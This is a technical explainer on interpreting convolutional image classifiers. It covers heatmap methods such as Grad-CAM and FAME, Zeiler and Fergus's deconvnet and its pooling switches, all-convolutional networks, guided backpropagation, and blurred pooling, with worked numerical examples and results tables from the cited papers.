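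When ResNet101 processed an ImageNet photograph of a bear, some positions in the feature map depended mainly on a small part of the animal, such as its head or an ear, while others depended on regions that stretched across its body and into the background. Three face-recognition networks of different depths gave different results on a face in profile. In the shallowest, each position depended on a fairly fixed area of the image. In the two deeper ones, IResNet50 and IResNet101, positions at the top of the map depended on the centre of the face rather than on the pixels at the same location in the image.

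Zhang and Günther conclude that the assumption fails for deeper networks and that enlarged feature maps are unreliable. Their pictures show clear failures, but they don't report how many positions are out of place or by how far. The procedure may also exaggerate the spread, because it can turn off a position's response by adding something that suppresses it as well as by removing what caused it. In their tests of FAME's heatmaps for whole classes, using more than 300 steps mainly added background. Geometry also explains some of the inward shift, though it doesn't make the heatmap correct. The receptive field of a position in the top row extends past the edge of the image, so most of the real pixels in it lie lower down.

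FAME can also explain a classification if it lowers a class score instead of silencing a position. Zhang and Günther compared its heatmaps with others on 5,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Overlap with the object (threshold 0.3) | Overlap (threshold 0.5) | Damage from removing the top 10% of pixels | Damage from removing the top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.8% | 23.4% | 0.27 | 2.26 |
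| FullGradCAM | 48.8% | 33.1% | 0.25 | 2.29 |
| FAME | 46.1% | 29.1% | 0.43 | 2.17 |

The overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the labelled object, divided by the total area the two cover. The damage columns show how much the network's performance drops when the most highlighted pixels are removed. FAME finds the most important tenth of the pixels much better than Grad-CAM, but the advantage disappears by the time half the pixels are removed. FAME took about 35 minutes on 700 pairs of faces, while Grad-CAM took 6. FullGradCAM, which has the best overlap, combines gradients from the input and every layer, so it does not depend on the final map alone.

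### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Heatmaps are hard to check because the pixels that matter to a network are usually unknown. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) avoided this problem by building a network that cannot use part of its input. They took a design similar to VGG-16, with a final map of 14×14, and permanently cut the connections between the bottom nine rows of that map and the classifier, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network's top five predictions still included the right class for 87.0% of ImageNet images.

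They then made 200 test images with one animal in the usable part and another at the bottom. About 22% of the strength of Grad-CAM's heatmaps fell in the unusable part. They measure strength as the square root of the summed squares, so an even heatmap would score 49%. Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the entire map, so a strong response appears in the heatmap even where the classifier ignores it. Zhou and colleagues' original method avoids this problem because a network that averages its maps gives every position the same weight.

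HiResCAM, a variant with a separate weight for each position, highlighted nothing in the unusable 24% of the image. But it also left the bottom 61% blank, because it treats the pixels under the nine disconnected rows as irrelevant. Many of those pixels can still affect the output through the five connected rows above. So enlarging the map assigns influence to the wrong pixels even when the weight at every position is right.

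### The case for the heatmaps

There is still a good argument for enlarging feature maps, which is that a response can depend on a pixel without depending on it much. Consider three layers of filters three pixels wide, in one dimension. The number of routes from each of the seven pixels in the receptive field to the response is:

```
1  3  6  7  6  3  1
```

In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved for simplified networks that influence approaches a bell curve as layers are added. The curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. In a trained network for labelling street scenes, the receptive field was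 505 pixels wide, but the region with a noticeable influence was only about 150 pixels across. Training had widened that region from about 100 pixels. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) used the same bell-curve model to measure the spread of influence in ResNet-50, and found that it grew from stage to stage roughly in line with the strides.

Responses also carry precise information about location. In *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) trained a simple classifier on the responses at a single position in a network much like AlexNet to identify the body part or object part there, such as a cat's left eye. The classifier was right 56% of the time with fourth-layer responses, whose receptive fields are 131 pixels wide, and 51% of the time with the best version of SIFT, a hand-designed description of image patches. For some parts,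 the classifier could locate the point more finely than the map's 16-pixel spacing.

Finally, the heatmaps can be used to locate objects. Zhou and colleagues drew boxes around the bright regions and had a top-five error of 37.1% on ImageNet's localisation test, using a network trained without labelled boxes. Among networks trained with boxes, AlexNet had an error of 34.2%, and one with the same basic design as theirs had an error of 26.7%.

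This evidence is weakest for off-centre positions and deeper networks, where FAME found the most displacement. Luo and colleagues and *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* both measured influence from the central position of a map, where a pull towards the centre of the image cannot show up. Objects in ImageNet photographs also tend to be near the middle, so a heatmap that drifts inwards may still land on the object. Long and colleagues tested a network with only five convolutional layers, and FAME's shallowest network also kept its positions in place.

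An enlarged map shows reasonably well which object a classifier relied on. It is much less reliable for telling whether the classifier relied on an elephant's ear or its forehead, particularly in a deep network or near the edge of the picture. Someone with only the 7×7 map cannot correct for this, because which pixels produced a response depends on the image as well as the weights. Both FAME and a 2013 method that projects a single activation back to the pixels need the original image to find those pixels.

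## The 2013 method that projects an activation back to pixels

A strong response deep in a network means that something in the input matched a filter's pattern, but the feature map does not show what the match looked like. To see it, Zeiler and Fergus proposed running the network in reverse, from a single response back to the pixels, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, released in 2013 and published at a conference in 2014. They call the reversed network a deconvnet, short for deconvolutional network.

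The idea came from the networks in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011), which had similar components and were trained to reconstruct images without labels. The 2013 deconvnet is not trained itself. It takes its filters from a trained classifier and its switches from an image.

Zeiler and Fergus examined a classifier that closely resembles AlexNet. It takes 224×224 colour images and has five convolutional layers, with max pooling after the first, second and fifth. Three more layers use the final feature maps to assign the image to one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Training it on 1.3 million photographs took about 12 days on one graphics card.

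### Running the network in reverse

The procedure is as follows:

1. Pass a reference image through the network and record the switches at every max-pooling layer.
2. Choose one response and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back in the position given by its switch, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify: apply ReLU.
5. Filter: apply the transposed versions of the layer's filters, which gives a reconstruction of the layer below.
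6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until reaching the pixels, leaving out step 3 where a layer has no pooling.

The 4×4 image from earlier is enough to try this out. Max pooling kept only the 27 from its feature map, and unpooling puts it back at the top right:

```
0  27
0   0
```

Rectifying changes nothing here, because there are no negative values. The filtering step then places a copy of the filter wherever there is a response, multiplied by that response. The 27 came from the filter's top-right position, which covers the last three columns and the first three rows of the image. Every row of the filter is (-1, 0, 1), so the result is:

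```
0  -27  0  27
0  -27  0  27
0  -27  0  27
0    0  0   0
```

Displayed with zero as grey, this is a vertical edge, dark on the left and bright on the right, in the same place as the edge in the image. (Software gets the same result by flipping the filter vertically and horizontally and sliding it over the map, with zeros around the border.)

The picture differs from the image, though. The 9 and 3 in the image's bottom row are missing. The dark column of -27s comes entirely from the filter, since the second and third columns of the image are equally black in those rows. The gradual slope from earlier also gives 27, so with the same switch it would produce the same picture. With a single layer, the deconvnet can only draw the filter, and the image determines its position and contrast.

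Deeper layers combine many such pieces. A second-layer filter in this classifier has 96 slices, and the filtering step places each one in its own first-layer channel. One second-layer response becomes up to 96 small patterns, and each positive value in them produces a copy of a first-layer filter.

Rectifying matters here because those patterns contain negative numbers. If the grid above were a feature map instead of an image, its -27s would become 0 before the next filtering step. Zeiler and Fergus rectify because the forward network's feature maps are never negative after ReLU, so the reconstructed ones should not be either. They also tried applying the reference image's ReLU mask, but the pictures were much less clear. Rectifying the signal is one of three rules researchers have used to pass it back through ReLU.

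Apart from this rule, the deconvnet is very similar to calculating a saliency map, the gradient of the chosen response with respect to the pixels. Zeiler and Fergus note this similarity, and the only other difference they list is that the deconvnet skips contrast normalisation, a step in the forward network that evens out the strength of responses across feature maps.

### Where the 27 goes

Without its switch, the 27 could go in any of the four positions in its window. Putting it at the bottom left, for example, would draw the same edge one pixel lower and one pixel further left. That error is small, but each additional pooling layer multiplies the number of possible positions.

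Suppose that a value passes back through a 2×2 pooling layer, a 3×3 filter with one slice, and a second 2×2 pooling layer. The first unpooling has four options. The filter then spreads the value over nine positions, and each of those belongs to a window of its own with four more options:

```
one slice:    4 × 4^9    = 4^10   = 1,048,576 arrangements
64 slices:    4 × 4^576  = 4^577  = about 10^347 arrangements
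```

The true numbers are lower, because rectifying removes some values. On the other hand, Zeiler and Fergus's classifier uses 3×3 pooling windows, which have nine positions each. The switches select the one arrangement that the reference image produced.

The switches are also the only part of the procedure that carries the image's layout. In their survey of visualisation methods, *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) write the backward filtering step without a bias, so doubling the chosen response doubles every number in the picture but leaves the pattern unchanged. The weights are also fixed for a given neuron, so if two photographs produce different patterns, the difference must come from the switches.

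The earlier model shows how large that difference can be. Zeiler and colleagues projected single responses from the same fourth-layer feature map using the switches of different photographs, and the results included a face, a cougar, a sunflower and a schooner. They also tried discarding the recorded positions. The reconstructions became jittery when they put each value in the centre of its window, and blurry when they spread it evenly over the window. Both changes made a classifier that used the reconstructions less accurate.

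Zeiler's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), describes a similar test on small classifiers. One used stochastic pooling, which picks a response from each window at random, favouring larger ones. Zeiler projected its third-layer maps for a photograph of a horse back to pixels. When the positions came from the network's own random choices, the picture looked much like one from max pooling, with small local distortions. When every position in a window was equally likely, almost all of the horse's structure disappeared, especially if the change affected the lower layers. Average pooling, which has no switches to record, gave a picture with no discernible structure.

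None of these experiments used the 2013 classifier, and the 2011 model may depend on its switches more than a classifier does, because it learned to reconstruct images using them. The experiments are still evidence against treating a projection as a picture of the weights alone.

Zeiler and Fergus write that the switches are specific to a given input image, so the projection of one activation "resembles a small piece of the original input image", with its parts weighted by how much they contributed to the activation. They also warn that the projections are not samples from the model, which would be images generated from what the network had learned. A classifier has no process for generating images, so the deconvnet can produce a picture of a dog's face only from a photograph that contains one.

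"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" also mentions the limitation that the method shows only one activation at a time, while a layer represents an image through many activations at once.

### What the pictures showed in each layer

Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which the classifier had not trained on. They picked feature maps at random from each layer and found each map's nine strongest activations across all the photographs. They projected each activation back to pixels separately and printed the result next to the photograph patch that had caused it.

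| Layer | What the nine pictures typically had in common |
|---|---|
| 2 | corners, and other combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | textures, such as mesh patterns, and printed text |
| 4 | parts typical of certain classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

Using nine activations instead of one shows which changes in the input have little effect on a unit, as well as what it responds to. If all nine pictures contain dogs in different poses, the unit still responds when the pose changes. Tolerance to such changes increased with network depth. The pictures also exaggerated some details, such as dogs' eyes and noses, which Zeiler and Fergus interpret as the parts that help the network tell classes apart.

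Other networks gave similar results. Zeiler's thesis describes a version of the classifier with larger middle layers, in which one fourth-layer map responded to children's faces and another to the noses and tongues of bears and koalas. Qin and colleagues ran the deconvnet on CaffeNet, a copy of AlexNet, for two randomly chosen neurons in each layer. They also found edges and corners in the first two layers, textures in the third and nearly whole objects in the last two. They considered the pictures clearer than synthesised ones, but the switches carry over some of that clarity from the photographs.

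The printed patches alone would usually have been enough to reach these conclusions, for example when all nine showed dogs' faces. Zeiler and Fergus describe an exception, a fifth-layer map whose nine patches seemed to have little in common. Because the projections showed the grass in the background and left out the objects in the foreground, Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the map responds to grass.

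This example makes a good case for the method, because the patches contained both the grass and the objects, and the projections separated them. The case would be stronger with a direct check, such as covering the grass to see whether the response fell, but Zeiler and Fergus do not report one for this map. Nine photographs out of 50,000 also show only a unit's strongest responses, and a map that responds most strongly to grass might respond moderately to many other things.

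Zeiler and Fergus also used the method to follow the network through training. For randomly chosen feature maps, they projected each map's strongest activation across the training set after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 passes through the data. The pictures from the lower layers settled within a few passes, while those from the upper layers took 40 to 50. They conclude that a network should train until it has fully converged. Some pictures changed suddenly between stages because a different photograph now produced the strongest response. Such a jump can make a unit look as if it has learned something new when its weights have changed only slightly.

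### A new first layer

Zeiler and Fergus also used pictures to look for faults in AlexNet's design, and found two. The first-layer filters were mostly very fine or very coarse patterns, with few in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing artifacts, which are false patterns that appear when a network samples an image too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus attribute these artifacts to the first layer's stride of 4.

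They reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The new filters were more distinct, fewer of them were "dead", and the aliasing artifacts in the second layer disappeared. Qin and colleagues describe dead filters as plain grey squares and say they can result from poor starting weights or training steps that are too large.

The deconvnet was needed only to find the second fault, since first-layer filters can be displayed directly. Zeiler and Fergus also watched those filters during training and saw a few grow until they dominated the rest. They fixed this by scaling down any filter whose weights exceeded a set size.

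The redesigned network was more accurate than AlexNet, but a comparison with the version in Zeiler's thesis makes this result harder to interpret. That version kept the 11×11 filters and the stride of 4, and enlarged layers 3, 4 and 5 from 384, 384 and 256 feature maps to 512, 1,024 and 512. The table gives the error rates on ImageNet's validation images. A top-five error means the right category was not among the network's five best guesses.

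| Network | Top-one error | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Smaller filters and strides | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Larger middle layers | 38.3% | 16.4% |
| Both changes | 37.5% | 16.0% |

Enlarging the middle layers, a change unrelated to the faults in the pictures, helped as much as fixing the first layer, but it increased training time from 12 days to about 24. The two changes together worked better than either alone, so the new first layer had a separate benefit.

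The pictures suggested a redesign that worked, but it is less clear that removing the artifacts was what helped. The redesign changed the filter size and the first layer's stride, and gave the second layer a stride of 2. Zeiler and Fergus did not test these changes separately, so the accuracy figures can't show which one helped. A smaller stride also produces larger feature maps, which keep more information whether or not the artifacts matter.

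Zeiler and Fergus averaged the predictions of six networks and reached a top-five error of 14.8% on the test images, compared with 16.4% for a group of five AlexNets. The winning entry in the 2013 ImageNet contest, Clarifai, had an error of 11.7%.

### Covering parts of the image

To check that the projections were accurate, Zeiler and Fergus covered part of a photograph with a grey square and moved the square across the image. At each position they recorded the classifier's probability for the correct category and the total activity of one fifth-layer feature map, the one that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. If the map's projection was accurate, the map's activity should drop when the square covered the part of the photograph shown in the projection.

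That happened in the three published examples. In the first, a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the projection showed the dog's face. Covering the face reduced both the feature map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". With the face hidden and the ball visible, the classifier's most probable label became "tennis ball".

In the other two examples, the strongest map and the classifier depended on different things. In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest map responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In one labelled "Afghan hound", which contained several objects, the strongest map responded to faces, while the classifier relied on the dog. Zeiler's thesis adds the example of an ambulance, where the strongest map responded to the front wheel but the classification depended on many parts of the vehicle. An accurate projection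 of the strongest unit can therefore be a poor explanation of the network's decision.

Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the pictures correspond to what stimulates the feature map, and that this validates their other pictures too. The test's one real strength is that it uses only the forward network, so errors in the switches or the backward pass can't affect it. It gives good evidence that the highlighted region affects the map in these photographs.

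The grey-square test is weaker evidence for the details the projection shows inside that region. Hiding a whole face doesn't reveal whether a unit responds to eyes, fur or the outline of the head. A projection showing only a blurred spot over the face would have passed the same test as one showing the face in sharp detail. The square also adds its own edges and removes everything beneath it at once, so a drop in activity doesn't show which pattern the map was responding to.

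Three or four photographs are also a small sample for validating hundreds of pictures. Zeiler and Fergus tested only one map per photograph, so they would not have noticed if the other maps had produced nearly the same picture. *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) later found that a deconvnet's picture depends surprisingly little on which neuron the researcher chooses.

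## What changed when max pooling was removed

The deconvnet needs a photograph because max pooling discards positions, and only the photograph's switches can restore them. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) trained networks without max pooling, mainly to find out which components a convolutional network needs for high accuracy. Because these networks had no switches, the paper could also try projecting a unit back to pixels without first choosing a photograph. This worked in the first three layers but failed in the higher ones.

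### Max pooling as a limiting case

Springenberg and colleagues start from a formula that covers several kinds of pooling, the p-norm. For a window of responses f1, f2 and so on, it is:

```
s = (|f1|^p + |f2|^p + ...)^(1/p)
```

The number p controls how much the largest response dominates. For the earlier window, with 0 and 27 above 3 and 9, the results are:

| p | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39 |
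| 2 | 28.62 |
| 4 | 27.08 |
| approaching infinity | 27 |

With p = 1, the output is the sum of the four responses, which is four times their average. As p grows, the output approaches the largest response, 27, so max pooling is the limiting case.

A convolution with the same window and stride as max pooling takes the same responses as input, but it mixes the channels and has learned weights. Replacing pooling with a convolution therefore lets the network learn how to downsample the feature map. One convolution with ReLU can't compute a maximum, but two layers can, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a - b).

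Springenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons why pooling might help. It might make the network less sensitive to small changes in the image. It shrinks the feature maps, so later filters cover more of the image. It also keeps the channels separate, which might make training easier. They guess that only the shrinking is crucial, so any other way of shrinking the maps should work about as well.

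### Four versions of the same network

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with three base networks, A, B and C. Model C, the deepest, starts with two 3×3 convolutions, then a 3×3 max pooling with a stride of 2, then two more convolutions and another pooling. They trained each base network in four versions:

| Version | How it shrinks the maps | Error, model A | Error, model B | Error, model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
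| Base | max pooling | 12.47% | 10.20% | 9.74% |
| Strided | no pooling; the convolution before it gets a stride of 2 | 13.46% | 10.98% | 10.19% |
| All-convolutional | an extra convolution with a stride of 2 replaces the pooling | 10.30% | 9.10% | 9.08% |
| Control | the same extra convolution with a stride of 1, then max pooling | 10.21% | 9.33% | 9.31% |

Dropping the pooling and increasing the stride raised the error by 0.45 to 0.99 percentage points. Replacing the pooling with a convolution lowered the error, but also added weights (about 1.4 million instead of 1.3 million for model C). The control keeps the pooling but also has the extra weights, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows.

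The results in those rows are nearly the same. Model A did slightly better with pooling, and models B and C did slightly better without it. The 0.23-point gap for model C is 23 of the 10,000 test images. Springenberg and colleagues report one result per network, for the best of four learning rates. The experiment is good evidence that these networks don't need max pooling, but not that removing it improves them.

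On ImageNet, a larger all-convolutional version of model B, with 12 convolutional layers, had a top-one error of 41.2%, compared with 40.7% for AlexNet. It had a sixth as many weights as AlexNet. There was no version with pooling at this scale to compare it with, so the result shows only that a network without pooling can come close to AlexNet.

Later designs also moved away from max pooling. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) counts four strided convolutions and one max pooling in the standard ResNet, and five strided convolutions and no max pooling in MobileNetV2. The 2013 method therefore has few or no switches to record in networks like these.

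### Projecting a unit back without a photograph

In the all-convolutional network, the deconvnet can start with a 1 at the chosen unit and work back through the filters, rectifying at each layer. This procedure does not use an input image, so it produces one fixed picture for each filter. Springenberg and colleagues made these pictures for the first three layers of their ImageNet network and found clear patterns in them.

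Image classifiers usually learn Gabor-like filters, which are small patches of stripes at a particular angle, in their first layer. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022) shows this for AlexNet. In the all-convolutional network, these patterns unexpectedly appeared only in the third layer.

Both networks have 11×11 filters with a stride of 4 in the first layer, so neither the filter size nor the stride explains the difference. The absence of pooling might, but the networks differ in other ways too. The all-convolutional network's second layer has 1×1 filters, which only mix channels, and its third has 3×3 filters. By the receptive field formula, a third-layer unit depends on a region 1 + 10 + 0 + (2 × 4) = 19 pixels wide. Without an otherwise identical network that has pooling, we can't tell which of these differences moved the stripes.

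In the higher layers, the method produced no sharp or recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues attribute this to the invariance of the units there. A single picture can show the roughly one pattern that a low-layer unit responds to, but a high-layer unit responds to many variants of something, so "there is no single image maximally activating those neurons", and a reference image is needed to select one variant.

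InceptionV1's boundary detector, which adds ReLU(L - R) and ReLU(R - L) for the fine texture on its left and right, makes it possible to check this reasoning by hand. If a signal of 1 travels back from the detector with no photograph, it reaches both of the units that feed it as 1, and rectifying leaves it unchanged. The two units then contribute:

```
                        L    R
from ReLU(L - R):      +1   -1
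from ReLU(R - L):      -1   +1
total:                  0    0
```

The picture is blank, although the detector responds strongly to texture on either side. A photograph with more texture on the left would fix this. The second unit's response to that photograph is 0, so masking out the unit leaves +1 on the left and -1 on the right, which correctly shows one variant.

Invariance can ruin a picture made without a photograph because one backward pass adds all the variants together. But the explanation goes too far if it rules out any meaningful picture of a high-level unit without a reference image. An image with texture only on the left activates the detector perfectly well. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) had already synthesised images for the output classes of an ImageNet classifier without using a photograph of the class, and different aspects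 of a class's appearance are visible in them.

Springenberg and colleagues also did not measure how invariant their units were, so they could not check whether the most invariant ones had the worst pictures. A deep unit that responds to only one pattern might also have a bad picture if the units that feed it are invariant.

### Three ways back through ReLU

Springenberg and colleagues went back to using a reference image to visualize the higher layers. They built on two existing methods, the deconvnet and the saliency map.

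Simonyan and colleagues, who introduced the saliency map for these networks, had compared the two methods layer by layer and found that they differ only at ReLU. At a convolution, both methods pass the signal back through the same flipped filter. At max pooling, the gradient goes entirely to the position that held the largest value, which is the position the switch records.

Let x be the number that entered a ReLU when the photograph passed forward through the network, and R the signal now coming back to it. The rules are:

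```
saliency map:            pass R on if x > 0, otherwise 0
deconvnet:               pass R on if R > 0, otherwise 0
guided backpropagation:  pass R on if x > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0
```

Guided backpropagation is Springenberg and colleagues' own method. Here are all three rules applied to four positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input x | 2 | -1 | 3 | -4 |
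| Returning signal R | -2 | 3 | 1 | -1 |
| Saliency map | -2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At position 1, the unit was active for this photograph, and the -2 means that increasing its response would reduce the response under study. The saliency map keeps the -2, but the deconvnet replaces it with 0. At position 2, the unit was inactive and would stay inactive after a tiny change to the photograph, so its gradient is 0. The deconvnet still passes the 3 back because its rule doesn't depend on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation keeps only position 3, where the unit was active and increasing its response would increase the response under study.

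Zeiler and Fergus rectified the backward signal instead of applying the ReLU mask, and guided backpropagation does both. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to block negative signals, which come from units that reduce the response they were trying to visualize.

Because guided backpropagation blocks negative signals, its pictures are not true gradients. Only the saliency map predicts how the response would change if someone altered a pixel slightly. A guided picture also leaves out whatever inhibits the unit. A unit that responds to fur but is suppressed by grass could have the same guided picture as one that responds to fur and ignores grass. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) groups guided backpropagation with several later methods that also filter out negative signals, and concludes that this filtering makes the result line up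 with the input image.

### The comparison with pooling added after training

Springenberg and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with the deconvnet, which normally needs switches, by replacing the trained network's strides with 2×2 max pooling. They then visualized the strongest activations in the highest layers for four photographs. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them.

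Even with switches, the deconvnet did worse than guided backpropagation. Springenberg and colleagues point out that this comparison may be unfair, because the network was trained without max pooling. As a control, they repeated it on CaffeNet, the copy of AlexNet, which was trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, got the same result with VGG-16 on photographs of a bird and a saxophone.

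All these comparisons judge sharpness by eye on a few photographs. Sharpness is a poor measure of accuracy, since a method that only traced the outlines in the photograph would also produce a sharp picture. This is a serious concern here because *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that guided backpropagation essentially recovers the input image, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the method's insensitivity to the weights rules out strong claims about how a particular model reasons.

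### How ReLU masks stand in for switches

Springenberg and colleagues write that the pattern of ReLU activations in a sense "substitutes the switches". In the earlier 2×2 window, a signal returning through max pooling goes only to the position of the 27, which the switch recorded. In a strided network, the signal can return to all four positions, and the ReLU mask keeps the three with positive values (27, 3 and 9).

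A single ReLU mask therefore restricts the path of the backward signal less than a pooling switch does, but there are far more masks, because every layer with a ReLU has one, whether or not it shrinks the map. In the first layer of the all-convolutional ImageNet network, a 224×224 photograph produces about 54×54 responses in each of 96 channels, so the mask has about 280,000 yes-or-no entries. The photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, so a backward pass has plenty of information about it even without switches.

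Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, treat masks and switches as two forms of the same thing. For any one image, a ReLU multiplies each number by 1 or 0, and max pooling passes on one position from each window. If those choices are held fixed, the whole network acts as a single large filter over the pixels, apart from its biases:

```
f(x) = W(x) · x
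```

In a network with only convolutions, ReLU and max pooling, a deep unit's saliency map gives the weights W of the linear filter that the unit applies to a particular image. A different image can change the ReLU masks and max-pooling switches, and so change W. For example, a unit that detects texture boundaries has W = (1, -1) when there is more texture on the left and W = (-1, 1) when there is more on the right. A deep unit therefore has no single W to display, unlike a first-layer filter, whose weights are the same for every image.

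Satkiewicz and colleagues think that hard masks and switches make the picture unstable, because a tiny change in the image can add or remove a whole piece of the picture. In the backward pass only, they replace the 1 or 0 of a ReLU mask with a value between them from the cumulative normal curve. With a standard deviation of 1, the four positions in the table above would become (-1.95, 0.48, 1.00, 0.00). Position 2 now contributes a little because its forward input was just below zero. They also soften max pooling, so positions other than the maximum receive some of the signal.

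They tested this approach on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two convolutional networks and a transformer. Replacing the gradient in four existing methods improved the average score in 46 of 60 comparisons. They also changed photographs step by step in the direction that their method gave for "ostrich". After ten steps, ostrich-like necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that had contained no ostrich. Tracing a photograph's outlines could not produce a beak, so the beaks must come from what the network learned about ostriches. The result still depends on which photograph the method starts from.

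### Blurred pooling

Strides and max pooling share a weakness that affects both feature maps and backward pictures: they keep some positions of a grid and skip the rest. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) notes that max pooling makes a network more stable under small shifts in some cases and more sensitive in others. Zhang shows how it can do harm with a row of eight numbers, treated as a loop so that the last number is next to the first:

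```
input:                          0    0     1    1     0    0     1    1
larger of each and the next:    0    1     1    1     0    1     1    1
blurred:                        0.5  0.75  1    0.75  0.5  0.75  1    0.75
```

Max pooling with a stride of 2 is equivalent to calculating the second line and keeping every other number, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the input moves by one position, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, and the pattern is lost. Skipping numbers causes this loss, since the output of the larger-value step moves along with the input.

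Zhang solves this by blurring between the two steps. The third line shows the result of replacing each number with a quarter of its left neighbour plus half of itself plus a quarter of its right neighbour. Keeping every other number now gives either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other than before. The same fix works for a strided convolution if you run it with a stride of 1, apply ReLU, then blur and skip.

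Zhang retrained standard ImageNet networks with this change. In the table, consistency is how often a network gives two shifted copies of a photograph the same label. The blur here is wider, with five weights.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, blurred | Consistency, original | Consistency, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.6% | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 72.3% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
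| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 72.5% | 86.5% | 87.8% |

Consistency improved in every network, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, although Zhang had expected that blurring might lose useful information. But the remaining inconsistency is large, and a revised version of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found a relatively small benefit from blurring in its own tests on ImageNet networks. For images unlike the training photographs, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing a blurred network's top prediction.

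Average pooling already blurs the feature map slightly. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) says that this helps when the input is shifted, but cites earlier work in which max pooling generalised better. Zhang's method keeps the maximum operation and adds a blur.

Blurring can also remove fine detail. *Layerwise Tunable Lifting Scheme for the Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) splits an image of a cracked surface into coarse and fine parts, and most of the cracks disappear from the coarse part. This is less of a problem for Zhang's method, because a convolutional filter can detect a crack before the blur spreads out the filter's response. But the responses to two nearby cracks could still merge into one.

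*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) describes two newer approaches. One varies the strength of the blur with the local content of the image. The other, adaptive polyphase sampling, compares the possible sets of positions to keep and chooses the one with the most energy (the sum of squares), without blurring. In the second line of Zhang's example, the two sets are 0, 1, 0, 1, with energy 2, and 1, 1, 1, 1, with energy 4. The method picks 1, 1, 1, 1 wherever the row starts, so its output does not depend on the shift.

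When someone interprets the network by sending a signal backward, a fixed blur routes the signal the same way for every image, as average pooling does. Adaptive sampling depends on the image, so the backward pass needs a record of which set of positions the network kept. That record is a kind of switch, but it covers a whole map instead of a single window.

### Grid patterns in the pictures

Skipping positions also leaves marks in pictures made by a backward pass. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 16×16 image in which every pixel is 1. A 2×2 kernel with the weights 1 and 1 above 1 and -1 moves across it with a stride of 2, so the windows do not overlap. The gradient of the summed output with respect to the pixels is the kernel itself, repeated like a tile, so it is -1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 everywhere else.

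The image is blank, so the regular pattern comes entirely from the kernel and stride. In a visualization of a real photograph, a viewer could mistake the pattern for texture. The 3×3 filters with a stride of 2 in the all-convolutional network have a similar problem, because their windows overlap unevenly. Away from the border, some pixels fall in one window, some in two and some in four.

Max pooling creates patterns in a different way. When a gradient of 8 passes back through a 2×2 window, max pooling sends all 8 to one position and nothing to the other three, while average pooling sends 2 to each. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much fine-grained variation the gradients of a ResNet-50 contained at each layer. This variation jumped at every max pooling layer, and the gradients showed a clear checkerboard. Replacing max pooling with average pooling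 weakened the checkerboard. Results were similar in VGG-16.

An untrained ResNet-50 showed much the same trend, so the fine patterns come largely from the network's design and reveal little about what it learned. Muzellec and colleagues removed the finest detail from the gradients, choosing a cut-off for each network and method. The filtered maps were better at identifying the pixels that affected the classification.

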